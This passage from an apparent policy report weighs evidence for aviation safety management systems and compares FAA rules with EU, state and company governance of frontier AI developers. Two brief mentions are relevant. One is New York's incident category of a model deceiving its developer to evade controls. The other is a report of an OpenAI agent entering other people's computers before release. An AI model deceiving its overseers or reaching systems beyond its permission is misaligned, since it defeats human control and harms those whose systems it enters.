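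The engine maker had received six warranty claims about the coupling in the previous five years. An FAA database held ten more reports, but manufacturers had no duty to search it. Under Part 5, the company would have had to analyse this kind of information, and it might then have rewritten the instructions. The FAA's conclusion is plausible because the evidence existed before the crash and the remedy would have cost little. However, Boeing also had plenty of evidence about its removal instruction and kept using the instruction.

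The second accident also happened in June 2015, when a floatplane on an air tour flew into a mountainside near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing all nine people on board. The NTSB attributed the crash to the pilot's decision to keep flying by sight into bad weather, and listed the lack of an SMS among the contributing factors. It also found that the company's managers condoned flying in poor visibility. Local tour firms competed for business, and the passengers had to be back before their cruise ship left.

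The company already had a policy that the pilot and a flight scheduler must both agree that a flight was safe, but staff did not follow it, and a new pilot made the decision. The FAA suggested that an SMS would have required the company to audit its procedures, which could have revealed that staff were ignoring the policy. But managers who condoned such flights might have ignored the audit too. The FAA's better argument was that an SMS leaves records that FAA inspectors can examine, which may make a company more careful and help the FAA find unsafe companies.

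In the third case, a tour helicopter came down in the sea off Hawaii after a drive shaft failed, and a passenger drowned. No qualified mechanic had been present throughout the work on the shaft, and several inspections were overdue. Both lapses broke existing rules. Even without an SMS, an inspector checking the maintenance records might have found the overdue inspections, so the case supports more frequent checks by inspectors at least as well as the new rule.

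A later accident shows a deeper problem with the FAA's method. In January 2020, a charter helicopter whose operator already had an SMS crashed in Calabasas, California, killing nine people. The NTSB found that the SMS was less effective because the operator lacked a documented policy and safety assurance evaluations. The FAA still listed the crash among ten more accidents, in 2020 and 2021, that an SMS could potentially have prevented.

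The FAA's reasoning is fair in one sense, because the operator's system would not have met Part 5. But if accidents at companies without an SMS support the rule, and accidents at companies with a poor SMS support a better one, then no accident can count against the claim that SMSs reduce accidents. Testing that claim would require deciding which companies have an adequate system before the accidents happen, then comparing their records with those of other companies.

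### What the volunteers reported

The FAA described its evidence from companies that had voluntarily adopted an SMS as anecdotal. One participant said that its executives now learned of new safety issues sooner, and that its managers took formal action in less than 90 days on low-risk issues and within hours on high-risk ones. Another reported a substantial drop in the main categories of risk it tracked.

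The first of these reports describes something an SMS is supposed to do, and the company could have checked it against its own records. The second is harder to interpret because the company chose the categories and scored the risks itself. The FAA's final rule gives no comparison with similar companies outside the programme.

Results from volunteers may also not apply to the operators that have not joined. In October 2023, only 45 charter and commuter operators were in the FAA's voluntary programme, about 2 per cent of the companies that the rule would cover. Firms that volunteer for extra safety work may have been safer than their competitors to begin with. The NTSB saw the low participation as a reason for a mandate.

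In comments on the rule, Phoenix Air Group said it knew of no study showing that an SMS reduced accidents. But another commenter, the consultancy Aviation Safety Solutions, claimed that operators at the top stage of a voluntary industry standard for business aircraft had gone 20 years without a fatal accident. The FAA said it did not have the data to confirm this.

### The 2012 review of published studies

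The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents, commissioned a broader search for evidence. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, looked for peer-reviewed studies in English, from any industry, that had measured a safety outcome. He found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met his criteria.

Only three of the 37 studies concerned aviation, and none concerned railways. Most looked at protecting workers from injury. Only 14 dealt with systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, which is the main purpose of an airline's SMS.

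The quality of the evidence was low. Only one study was a randomised trial, and it did not measure whether safety improved. In another 17, researchers compared groups of organisations over the same period but did not assign them at random. The other 16 had no comparison group. Many of these 33 studies relied on companies or employees to rate themselves.

Nineteen of the 37 studies used objective measures such as accident rates or observed behaviour. The results below come from those 19, except for the randomised trial.

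| Setting | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and chemical firms (two studies) | Accident rates at firms with a certified SMS | Significantly lower than at other firms |
| Major hazard sites in Europe | Whether an audit of the SMS could predict injuries or leaks of dangerous substances | It could not |
| Several industries in the United States | Whether a good everyday safety record went with fewer catastrophes | No real relationship |
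| Offshore oil and gas in the United Kingdom | Which management practices went with fewer accidents | Management commitment and health promotion |
| Road maintenance in Australia | Whether workers' views of safety management matched their behaviour | No relationship |
| 15 manufacturing sites (randomised trial) | The quality of safety programmes | Did not measure safety outcomes |

Most studies of workplace injuries found some benefit from an SMS, but researchers disagreed about which parts produced it. In Thai construction, for example, they credited accident investigation, audits, safety incentives and subcontractor management. In American manufacturing, they credited finding hazards, tracking hazard controls and promoting health.

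The two results on certified firms are the most favourable to SMS, but they may partly reflect which firms seek certification, because a well-run factory with few accidents would pass the assessment more easily. To separate the effect of an SMS from that of management quality, researchers would need to follow firms before and after they adopted one, alongside similar firms that did not.

Thomas is more confident in his summary than his results justify. He wrote there that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents and improve safety in high-risk industries", but in his discussion he wrote that even the latest research could not adequately answer the question for rare, severe accidents. The second statement fits the studies better. Darby (2013), in *SMS Under the Microscope*, reviewed the work for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine and asked whether advocates had "oversold" the concept.

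An earlier review was also disappointing. Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott concluded in 2006 that accidents had fallen less than expected since companies adopted safety management systems. They added that most practitioners still believed in an "effective" system and blamed companies for not adopting one. That explanation makes the belief hard to disprove, and the FAA's treatment of the Calabasas crash has the same weakness.

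Thomas defended SMS with an argument that does not depend on statistics. Nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes, because it is obvious why they work. Similarly, a company must find out what caused an accident to stop it from recurring. This is a good argument for investigating accidents but a weaker one for the whole package, because a company can run every part of an SMS without fixing the hazard, whereas a parachute either opens or does not. It also does not show that a legal duty would make a reluctant company investigate well.

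The ATSB has since begun another study, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, after several investigations found significant problems with how airlines set up and used their systems. The study, still under way in June 2026, aims to identify common deficiencies and ways to improve the guidance. It should help airlines run better systems, but a study of deficiencies will not show how many accidents an SMS prevents.

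### Canada's experience with inspections

Canada adopted SMS before the United States required it. Since 2008 its regulator, Transport Canada, has applied the approach to airlines whose aircraft carry at least 20 passengers and to the companies that maintain those aircraft. Canada's auditors examined how the regulator inspected companies, not whether accidents had become rarer, so their main lessons concern the effect of SMS on the regulator.

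Under the new approach, inspectors assessed a company's systems, then checked a sample of aircraft or records to see whether the systems worked. Previously, they had examined many more aircraft in detail. A senior Transport Canada official told Parliament that there was still a need "to go and kick the tires occasionally".

The auditor general examined this oversight in 2008 and 2012. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Chapter 5, Oversight of Civil Aviation* (2013) summarises both audits and the department's replies. In 2008 the auditors found weaknesses in how Transport Canada had managed the change to SMS. The department did not know how many inspectors and engineers it would need, or with what skills, and by 2012 it still had not worked out how many.

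The 2012 audit was favourable about the rules, which met ICAO's standards, and about the manuals for inspectors. The problems lay in the inspections themselves:

- Transport Canada carried out only 67 per cent of the inspections it had planned.
- Inspectors had prepared a plan before starting work in only about 35 per cent of the files that the auditors reviewed.
- There was no clear limit on how long a company could operate without an inspection.
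- The department took more than ten years to address some of the safety issues it had identified.

An MP also quoted the auditor general's finding that about 70 per cent of aviation companies were not inspected in 2010–11, according to openparliament.ca, although the department's national schedule called for an inspection every year. This is compatible with the 67 per cent figure if the department had not planned to visit many of the companies that year.

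Understaffing at Transport Canada probably contributed to the missed inspections. The department had 881 inspector posts, but an official said the share filled was in the "high 80s" per cent, which implies roughly 100 vacancies. The auditors blamed delays in the staffing plans on a long reorganisation and resistance from some inspectors. The missed inspections therefore cannot be attributed to SMS alone, although the new approach needed trained inspectors that the department did not yet have.

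Transport Canada accepted that it had to improve. It decided to inspect companies every one to five years, depending on the risk, and said it had trained 99.2 per cent of its inspectors in the new procedures. It had also tried to use companies' financial health as a sign of risk, but stopped because its inspectors generally lacked the skills to judge companies' finances.

None of this shows that flying in Canada had become more dangerous. *Auditor General of Canada Identifies TCCA Safety Oversight Weaknesses* (Avionics News, 2012) quotes the auditor general, Michael Ferguson, as saying that the country had "an excellent aviation safety track record". A regulator can miss a third of its planned inspections for several years without an increase in crashes, either because the airlines' own systems are working or because crashes are so rare that the extra risk has not yet caused one. The Canadian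 record does not show which explanation is correct.

Ferguson found similar problems on the railways, where Transport Canada had to check the safety management systems of 31 companies. Reuters reported that he criticised inadequate audits, poorly trained staff and too little attention to high-risk railways.

### Why accident statistics cannot settle the question

Researchers would ideally compare accident rates at similar airlines with and without an SMS. They cannot do this for large American airlines today, because all of them have one. Comparing the years before and after the 2018 deadline is little better, because some airlines had already adopted an SMS voluntarily.

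Passenger deaths were also too rare for a comparison to work. Airlines had gone nine years without one when a passenger died on Southwest Flight 1380. That period began before the mandate and covered most of the time in which airlines were adopting an SMS, so the number of deaths could not fall any further after the deadline, however well the new systems worked.

The FAA could get better statistics from charter and commuter operators, because they have more accidents, but chance would still make the results hard to interpret. If all these operators adopted an SMS and this prevented all 35 accidents the FAA had identified, the five-year total would fall from 215 to 180.

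If accidents happen independently, a total of around 215 will vary by about 15 in either direction through luck. Even if the SMS did nothing, a fall of 35 between two five-year periods would therefore happen about one time in 20. If the systems prevented only half of the 35 accidents, the fall would be 17 or 18, and a fall that large would happen by chance about one time in five. An effect would be easier to see if only serious accidents were counted, since the FAA expects the benefit there.

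Other changes would also complicate the comparison. The number of flights may rise or fall, and newer aircraft may have better equipment. The FAA changed how it responds to violations in 2015, the same year it issued the airline SMS rule. Airlines were also pooling more of their safety data. According to the FAA, the accident rate had already fallen substantially in the ten years before the rule, so a further fall might only continue that trend.

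The FAA could still do a better study. Existing charter and commuter operators have until May 2027 to comply, and some will finish well before others. The agency could record when each operator's system started working, along with its flying hours and past accidents, and compare early adopters with late ones. The early adopters might already be better managed, but researchers could check this by comparing the two groups' records from before either had an SMS. Once every operator has a system, it will be too late to collect most of this information reliably.

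### What safety reports and flight data can show

Because crashes are rare, airlines and regulators also count less serious events. The National Academies describe three main sources of this data: flight recorders, voluntary reports from staff, and observers who ride in the cockpit on normal flights. Each produces far more data than accidents do. NASA's reporting system for the whole American industry received more than 106,000 reports in 2023.

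The number of reports is a good sign of whether staff are willing to report, but a poor measure of danger. Suppose Larkfield receives 200 reports in the year before it adopts an SMS and 400 in the year after. Its flights may have become more dangerous, or its pilots may now trust the system enough to report errors they used to hide. If the number then fell back to 200, managers could not tell whether pilots were making fewer errors or trusted the system less.

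Flight recorders avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. An airline can set limits for a safe landing approach, such as a range of speeds, and count how often its aircraft go outside them. If Larkfield's SMS led to a new procedure and unstable approaches then fell from 3 per cent of landings to 1 per cent, that would be fairly good evidence that the procedure worked.

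It would be weaker evidence that Larkfield was less likely to crash. A recorder shows only what it measures, and the National Academies point out that a pilot's confusion over an automated system may leave little trace in the data. Another reason for caution is that the American study in Thomas's review found no real link between everyday safety and catastrophes. The measures will usually be much more useful for assessing particular hazards than the company's overall risk.

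Airlines are also hard to compare with one another because they may use different recorder formats and ask different questions in their reporting systems. Airlines consider some of the data confidential, and pilots worry about how it might be used. A national programme gathers data from most of the industry under strict protections that took more than 15 years to develop. The FAA would need similar protections to evaluate SMS with this information, since airlines might otherwise stop sharing or even collecting it.

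How a company responds to reports may be a better measure of its SMS than how many it receives. An evaluator could record how long managers took to act on each serious hazard, and whether they later checked that the risk control had worked. The volunteer that reported acting within hours was describing this kind of measure. At Boeing, an evaluator using it would have found a risk assessment still unfinished after seven months.

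### Is an SMS just paperwork?

Small operators are most likely to find an SMS burdensome. NBAA (2023), the business aviation association, told the FAA that over 800 of almost 2,000 charter and commuter companies were single-pilot, single-captain or basic operations. Most of the companies had only one or two aircraft. NBAA supported SMS in principle, but said the FAA's proposal offered these companies no feasible way to comply.

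The FAA's concessions to the smallest firms, such as letting them keep the system in a notebook, reduce the cost but also weaken the case for including them in the mandate. A pilot who works alone already knows about the hazards she has seen, and no one else in the company is there to read her notes. She might still benefit from a routine that makes her think about a new route before flying it, but the FAA's accident count gives little indication of how much.

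Large companies, by contrast, can produce excellent documents without changing what they do. A witness discussing railways told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an SMS depends on a mature safety culture, according to openparliament.ca. He said that some companies with the least mature cultures care only about getting around the rules, and that companies with similar systems on paper can differ greatly in practice. His point also fits the Ketchikan tour company, which had a sensible policy that its staff did not follow.

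Thomas suggested that paperwork could even make a company less safe. Regulators and consultants keep adding components to the standard SMS, and managers hesitate to remove any of them because nobody knows which ones matter. If the safety budget is fixed, each addition leaves less for the rest. He had no data showing this had happened, but his worry is reasonable. An airline with two safety staff might spend a week preparing for an audit instead of investigating a pilot's report.

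Part 5 has some protection against this, because companies can use the records they already have and can decide how to carry out most of the required steps. A company under pressure to satisfy an inspector may still write more than it needs.

### Is an SMS self-regulation?

Critics also say that an SMS lets companies regulate themselves, and this claim has some basis in history. Thomas traces these systems partly to the Robens Committee, which reviewed British workplace safety in the 1970s and recommended that companies take responsibility for managing their own risks. Lawmakers had previously relied on detailed rules and government inspectors. The British law that followed in 1974 adopted what its supporters called "self-regulation".

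On paper, however, a company with an SMS has less freedom than before, because Part 5 adds to the FAA's detailed rules without replacing them. Boeing had asked the FAA not to require an SMS, which it would have been unlikely to do if the rule let it regulate itself.

The criticism applies much more strongly to what regulators do in practice. A regulator with too few staff may treat a company's SMS as a reason to inspect less, as Canada's missed inspections suggest, or to tolerate violations, as the FAA did at Southwest. If nobody checks compliance with the detailed rules, the company gains freedom even though the law has not changed.

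UCTE (2014), a union of Canadian transport employees, argued that an SMS should be an added layer of safety and never replace unannounced inspections by inspectors who can revoke licences and impose fines. The union has an interest in inspectors' jobs, but it is right that audits and unannounced inspections find different things. An auditor can ask whether the airline has a process for tracking overdue maintenance, while an inspector who arrives without warning can look at an aircraft and see whether the work was done.

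A regulator could use a company's safety management system (SMS) to choose where to send inspectors, then use unannounced visits to test whether the company's reports are accurate. If the visits kept finding faults that the company had missed, the regulator would have evidence that the SMS was not working. Doing both takes more staff and skill than inspecting aircraft alone, at least at first. The National Academies concluded in 2024 that recent events suggested the FAA's safety office might already be struggling to regulate the whole system.

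### The evidence for the accountable executive

The case for requiring an SMS at airlines and manufacturers is reasonable but unproven. The studies of workplace injuries support it, and examples like the alternator coupling show how an SMS could prevent a crash. A regulator could sensibly adopt the requirement if it kept its ordinary inspections and measured the results, but it should not promise a particular reduction in accidents.

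There is less evidence for naming one accountable executive. The closest research concerns "management commitment", which usually means how seriously employees or managers think the company's leaders take safety. In the British offshore study, greater commitment was associated with lower accident rates. Several surveys also found that it was associated with safer behaviour, but the same people often rated both, and employees who like their company may rate it highly on everything.

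In one survey of high-risk industries in Taiwan, however, management commitment had no direct effect on safe work practices, while supervision, reporting and teamwork mattered more directly. Senior managers might still influence all three, for instance by hiring good supervisors.

Commitment to safety is also different from a legal designation, since an executive can have either without the other. None of the results that Thomas describes isolates the effect of naming an executive with control of money and staff. The FAA's 2015 rule introduced the role along with the rest of the SMS, so the accident record of American airlines cannot show the role's separate effect either.

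The volunteer's report of faster action by its managers hints that getting information to executives helps. But the improvement may have come from the reporting system rather than the executive's legal position. An accountable executive who receives no warnings can do little, and a good reporting system could also speed up decisions at a company where several executives share responsibility.

Researchers could test the role more directly by studying how airlines respond to hazards that are expensive to fix. They could compare airlines whose accountable executive controls the budget with airlines whose executive must ask a parent company for money, and measure how quickly each hires crews or cuts flights after a warning about fatigue. If the executives who control the budget acted no faster, that would be a good reason to doubt the FAA's four tests of authority. Such decisions happen far more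 often than crashes, so a study could produce useful results within a few years.

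## What comparable duties do frontier AI developers already have?

Frontier AI developers need no certificate to operate, but several laws now require the largest developers to write and follow policies for managing catastrophic risks. None of these laws requires a developer to name one executive who controls the money and the staff. That requirement is also the part of aviation's model with the least evidence behind it.

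The aviation rules can be reduced to five questions: whether the company must name a responsible person, whether an authority accepts that person, whether the company must run a documented risk management system, who checks that system, and whether the company can lose a licence.

### The laws, the code and the accord

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

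The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2026. Three states have passed their own:

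- California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its audits start in 2028.

All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Their heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

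At the federal level, there is a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

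### Must the company name a responsible person?

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement that names a main contact and two substitutes. The contact receives inquiries from the government, which a junior lawyer could do. The state office in charge can require other information in the statement, so New York could probably add the name of a responsible executive without a new law. It would be harder to use the statement to require that the executive control a budget.

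The California and New York laws also make large developers describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure they carry out their safety procedures. Each developer decides who is in charge of them.

Illinois goes a step further by requiring auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", according to DLA Piper (2026). The FAA also tests for empowerment, by checking whether the accountable executive controls money and staff. But the Illinois Act does not otherwise define "internal controls", so auditors will have to decide how much power is enough, and a developer could divide the job among several people. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), whereas at an airline the accountable executive, an insider, signs the safety policy.

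The European Code is much more specific. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and presumes that a developer complies if it allocates them as follows.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the Code | Nearest role at an American airline |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | None under Part 5 |
| Ownership: managing the risks | Senior executives who run the business that creates them, such as the head of research | Director of operations |
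| Support and monitoring | A senior executive who does not run that business, such as a chief risk officer | Director of safety |
| Assurance | For example, the head of internal audit | Internal auditors |

This is stricter than Part 5 because it gives the board a duty and separates the executive who monitors risk from the people who build the product. The 2019 review of the 737 MAX recommended a similar separation for manufacturers, but the FAA's 2024 rule does not require it.

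However, the Code has no accountable executive. If the head of research wants to release a model and the chief risk officer thinks the safety tests were too weak, the measure that allocates responsibility does not settle who decides. An airline's accountable executive would have the final say and would answer for the outcome.

The Code also requires boards and senior executives to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Computing power is a sensible addition because a safety team needs it to run tests. But the people responsible for risk receive these resources from others, whereas an accountable executive in aviation must control them.

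### Which roles have companies created for themselves?

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Most of the policies give some person or group a role in decisions about releasing models.

| Company | Who | Stated role in releases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2 of its policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make decisions on reports about a model's capabilities and safeguards |
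| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Makes recommendations on capability levels and safeguards |
| Cohere | Chief scientist | Final authority, delegated by the chief executive |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Final decision |
| Amazon | Senior leadership | Approves risk controls and decides whether to launch |
| Meta | A leadership team | Approves the model or asks for more testing or controls |
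| Naver | The board or its risk committee | Final decision on risks referred to it |
| Magic | A member of staff, to be appointed | None stated; reports to the board every quarter |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the role most like an airline post. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy made the officer responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the company designed and carried out the policy effectively. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the officer's duties may have changed.

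Cohere's chief scientist comes closest to meeting the FAA's first test, final authority over operations, because that one person decides whether a product is safe to release. But the chief executive delegated that authority and could presumably take it back. ICAO's annex lets an executive delegate tasks but not accountability, so an aviation regulator would probably treat the chief executive as the accountable executive.

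The accountability passages that METR quotes do not mention control of budgets or hiring. Some of the accountable people surely have that control, such as Amazon's senior leaders, who run the business. But a Responsible Scaling Officer could have a strong say over releases and still need someone else's approval to hire ten more evaluators.

### Does an authority accept the person?

Neither the European Code nor any of the three state laws gives an official the power to accept or reject a developer's safety executive. Under the Code, however, a signatory must state in its safety framework, the document that describes its risk procedures, how it has divided up responsibility. It must give the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework receiving the approvals that the developer's own governance requires.

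New York's RAISE Act requires a privately held developer to list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. The FAA collects a similar list from some airlines and can refuse them a certificate on financial grounds. A regulator could use New York's list to judge the people behind a company, but the Act doesn't require owners to pass a fitness test. A listed owner could keep their shares even if they had a terrible record.

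### Must the company run a documented risk management system?

Here the AI rules resemble aviation's most closely. Before a signatory of the Code puts a model on the European market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. During development it must also run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. Serious incidents feed back into the assessment, much as monitoring does in a safety management system (SMS).

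The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as an airline does under Part 5, but must justify them to the AI Office. The developer must also define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest level reached so far.

The state laws require developers to publish a framework covering similar subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, what they do when a model crosses them, and how they review safeguards before release or extensive internal use. Large developers must review the framework every year. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty begins in Illinois in 2028.

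These frameworks cover a narrower range of harm than an SMS. In New York and Illinois, a "catastrophic risk" involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Larkfield's misaligned runway lights, which might have wrecked one aircraft without killing anyone, would have fallen far below both thresholds.

The incident rules are narrower too. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count as critical only if they cause actual harm, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to an injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.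 The Code, by contrast, requires developers to analyze the root cause of a serious incident and any related pattern of near misses. Airlines learn much of what they know about safety from events in which nobody was hurt, so the state laws leave out a useful source of warnings.

The state laws are stronger than Part 5 on reports from employees. Part 5 requires a confidential channel but does not require reports to directors. California requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger. The developer must also send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and quarterly reports to officers and directors, excluding any who are implicated. Illinois has the same requirements, but its protection against retaliation covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk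 of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not be protected.

A developer can also loosen its own framework. New York penalises a large developer that breaks its framework, but lets it publish a weaker one if it gives a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Signatories of the Code have less room to loosen their frameworks, which must stay at least "state-of-the-art". Airlines have even less, because they make their risk decisions on top of detailed rules that they cannot rewrite.

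### Who checks it?

In Europe the AI Office reviews the documents, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and ask a provider to take corrective measures. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried about staffing, and in July 2025 they backed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, so that would mean roughly 7 to 20 people per company. The FAA had about 60 inspectors for American Airlines alone, although an airline has far more aircraft than a developer has models.

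The American states' rules rely more on written reports and do not place inspectors inside companies. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law-firm alert, explains that New York's office is a new one in the Department of Financial Services and can also write further rules. The developers pay for the office. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the attorneys general seek the civil penalties in all three states, and that California also lets employees sue over retaliation.

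Illinois will be the first state to require an outside check. New York's bill had a similar requirement, but legislators removed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes on the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

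These conditions address the most obvious conflicts of interest. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has some reason to be lenient to get the work again next year. Boeing's delegated staff faced a stronger form of this pressure because they were its employees. The audit also concerns compliance, so if a developer sets a lax danger threshold and sticks to it, the auditor could find nothing wrong. Anthropic's version 2.2 had the same limit, since its yearly outside review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". FAA inspectors at Southwest and American similarly confirmed that procedures existed but missed poor risk ratings.

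The White House accord also calls for an outside auditor. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, but a company that ignored that person would not be breaking any law.

### Is there a licence to lose?

New York's law superficially resembles a licensing law. From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Illinois has the same rule with yearly renewal.

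In practice this is registration, because the RAISE Act does not require the office to assess a developer's safety before accepting its statement, and gives the office no express power to revoke one. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. For more serious breaches, such as making false statements or failing to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, about the size of Boeing's $3.1 million penalty.

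The European Commission has more power. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. This is like grounding one type of aircraft, because the developer may still build and sell other models.

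China has the strictest control at the point of release. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, according to Zhang and colleagues. The authority reviews each model against criteria including socialist values, discrimination and reliability. The paper describes the rules as aimed mainly at harmful content and security, and recommends that regulators also require companies to test for catastrophic risks and publish frameworks like those in the West.

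### Which proposals come closer to aviation?

In 2026, U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte drafted *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill whose stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. A federal law could replace the state ones. Even if it didn't, it could affect Illinois, which will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict, which would require them to include independent audits.

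*The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a system much closer to aviation's. It follows a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, through a year under an imagined federal law based on the group's August 2026 blueprint. Unicorn files a safety framework that names its chief safety officer as the person accountable for carrying it out and as the regulator's main contact. The regulator must approve the framework. Then 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently inside the company, with access to test results and records of who raised concerns with whom.

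Before Unicorn uses a new model internally, a separate federal team has 30 days to test it. The team finds that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's own tests showed, and that it crosses one of the company's danger thresholds. The lead examiner sends the chief safety officer a letter of findings, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan. Unicorn stops using the model internally in the meantime, as its own framework requires.

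Each quarter, the examiners also make their own estimate of the share of Unicorn's research that AI systems do, and compare it with the company's reported figure. A similar check could have exposed some of the weak risk ratings at American Airlines.

The chief safety officer in this scenario is closer to an airline's director of safety than to its accountable executive. The officer is responsible for carrying out the framework, but the scenario does not specify whether the officer controls the budget, hires staff or can stop a release. The regulator approves the framework but not the officer. The blueprint deliberately avoids licensing training runs. Federal evaluators can delay a finished model, but the company has no general licence for the regulator to revoke.

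The scenario is fictional, so it shows how the parts are meant to work together but is not evidence that they would. Unicorn cooperates throughout, and the dispute ends within a few weeks. Real regulators can be more lenient, as the FAA was with Southwest.

### The five answers compared

The American airline in the first row is a large one operating under Parts 119 and 5.

| Regime | Named responsible person? | Does an authority accept the person? | Documented risk system? | Who checks? | Licence to lose? |
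|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American airline | Yes, one accountable executive, plus required managers | Managers' qualifications checked at entry; no separate approval of the executive | Yes, an SMS | FAA inspectors | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code | Several executives and a board body, under the voluntary Code | No | Yes | AI Office and Commission | No, but the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal |
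| California SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks | State offices, mainly through documents | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Contacts only | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks | State offices, mainly through documents | Registration only |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Contacts only; auditor assesses the senior staff responsible | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | Registration only |
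| White House accord | A board committee | No | Internal controls | Outside auditor | No |
| Companies' own policies | Some name an officer | No | Yes | Varies; some use outside reviewers | No |
| *The Frontier Scenario* (proposal) | Yes, a chief safety officer | No separate approval | Yes, approved by the regulator | Resident examiners and federal testers | No, but testing before use and release |

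## Which parts of the aviation model would work for frontier AI developers?

Lawmakers could add parts of the aviation model, such as the accountable executive, to the rules that already require the largest developers to write risk frameworks. Some parts would need little change, while others rely on things AI regulation does not yet have, such as a licence that a regulator can withdraw.

### An accountable executive for an AI developer

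Suppose a company called Wexcombe AI trains some of the world's most capable models. Its founder is the chief executive. A nonprofit foundation appoints most of the board and can veto a model's release on safety grounds. A cloud company supplies nearly all the computing power, owns a minority stake, and sells access to Wexcombe's models to its own customers.

A law like section 5.25 would make Wexcombe name one person who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. Lawmakers would first have to define those operations, because Wexcombe has no certificate that defines them, as an airline does. The definition should include training, testing and internal use as well as release, because a model can enter other people's computers before its developer releases it, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia in June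 2026.

The founder is the obvious candidate. He still qualifies despite the foundation's veto, because the veto can only stop a release, and he can still refuse one himself. He would fail the first test if the foundation, or the cloud company under the terms of its contract with Wexcombe, could make Wexcombe release a model he thought unsafe. The board approves his budget, as an airline's board usually does, but he can then spend and hire without asking another manager.

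| Candidate | Final authority | Controls money | Controls staff | Controls computing power (not a Part 5 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
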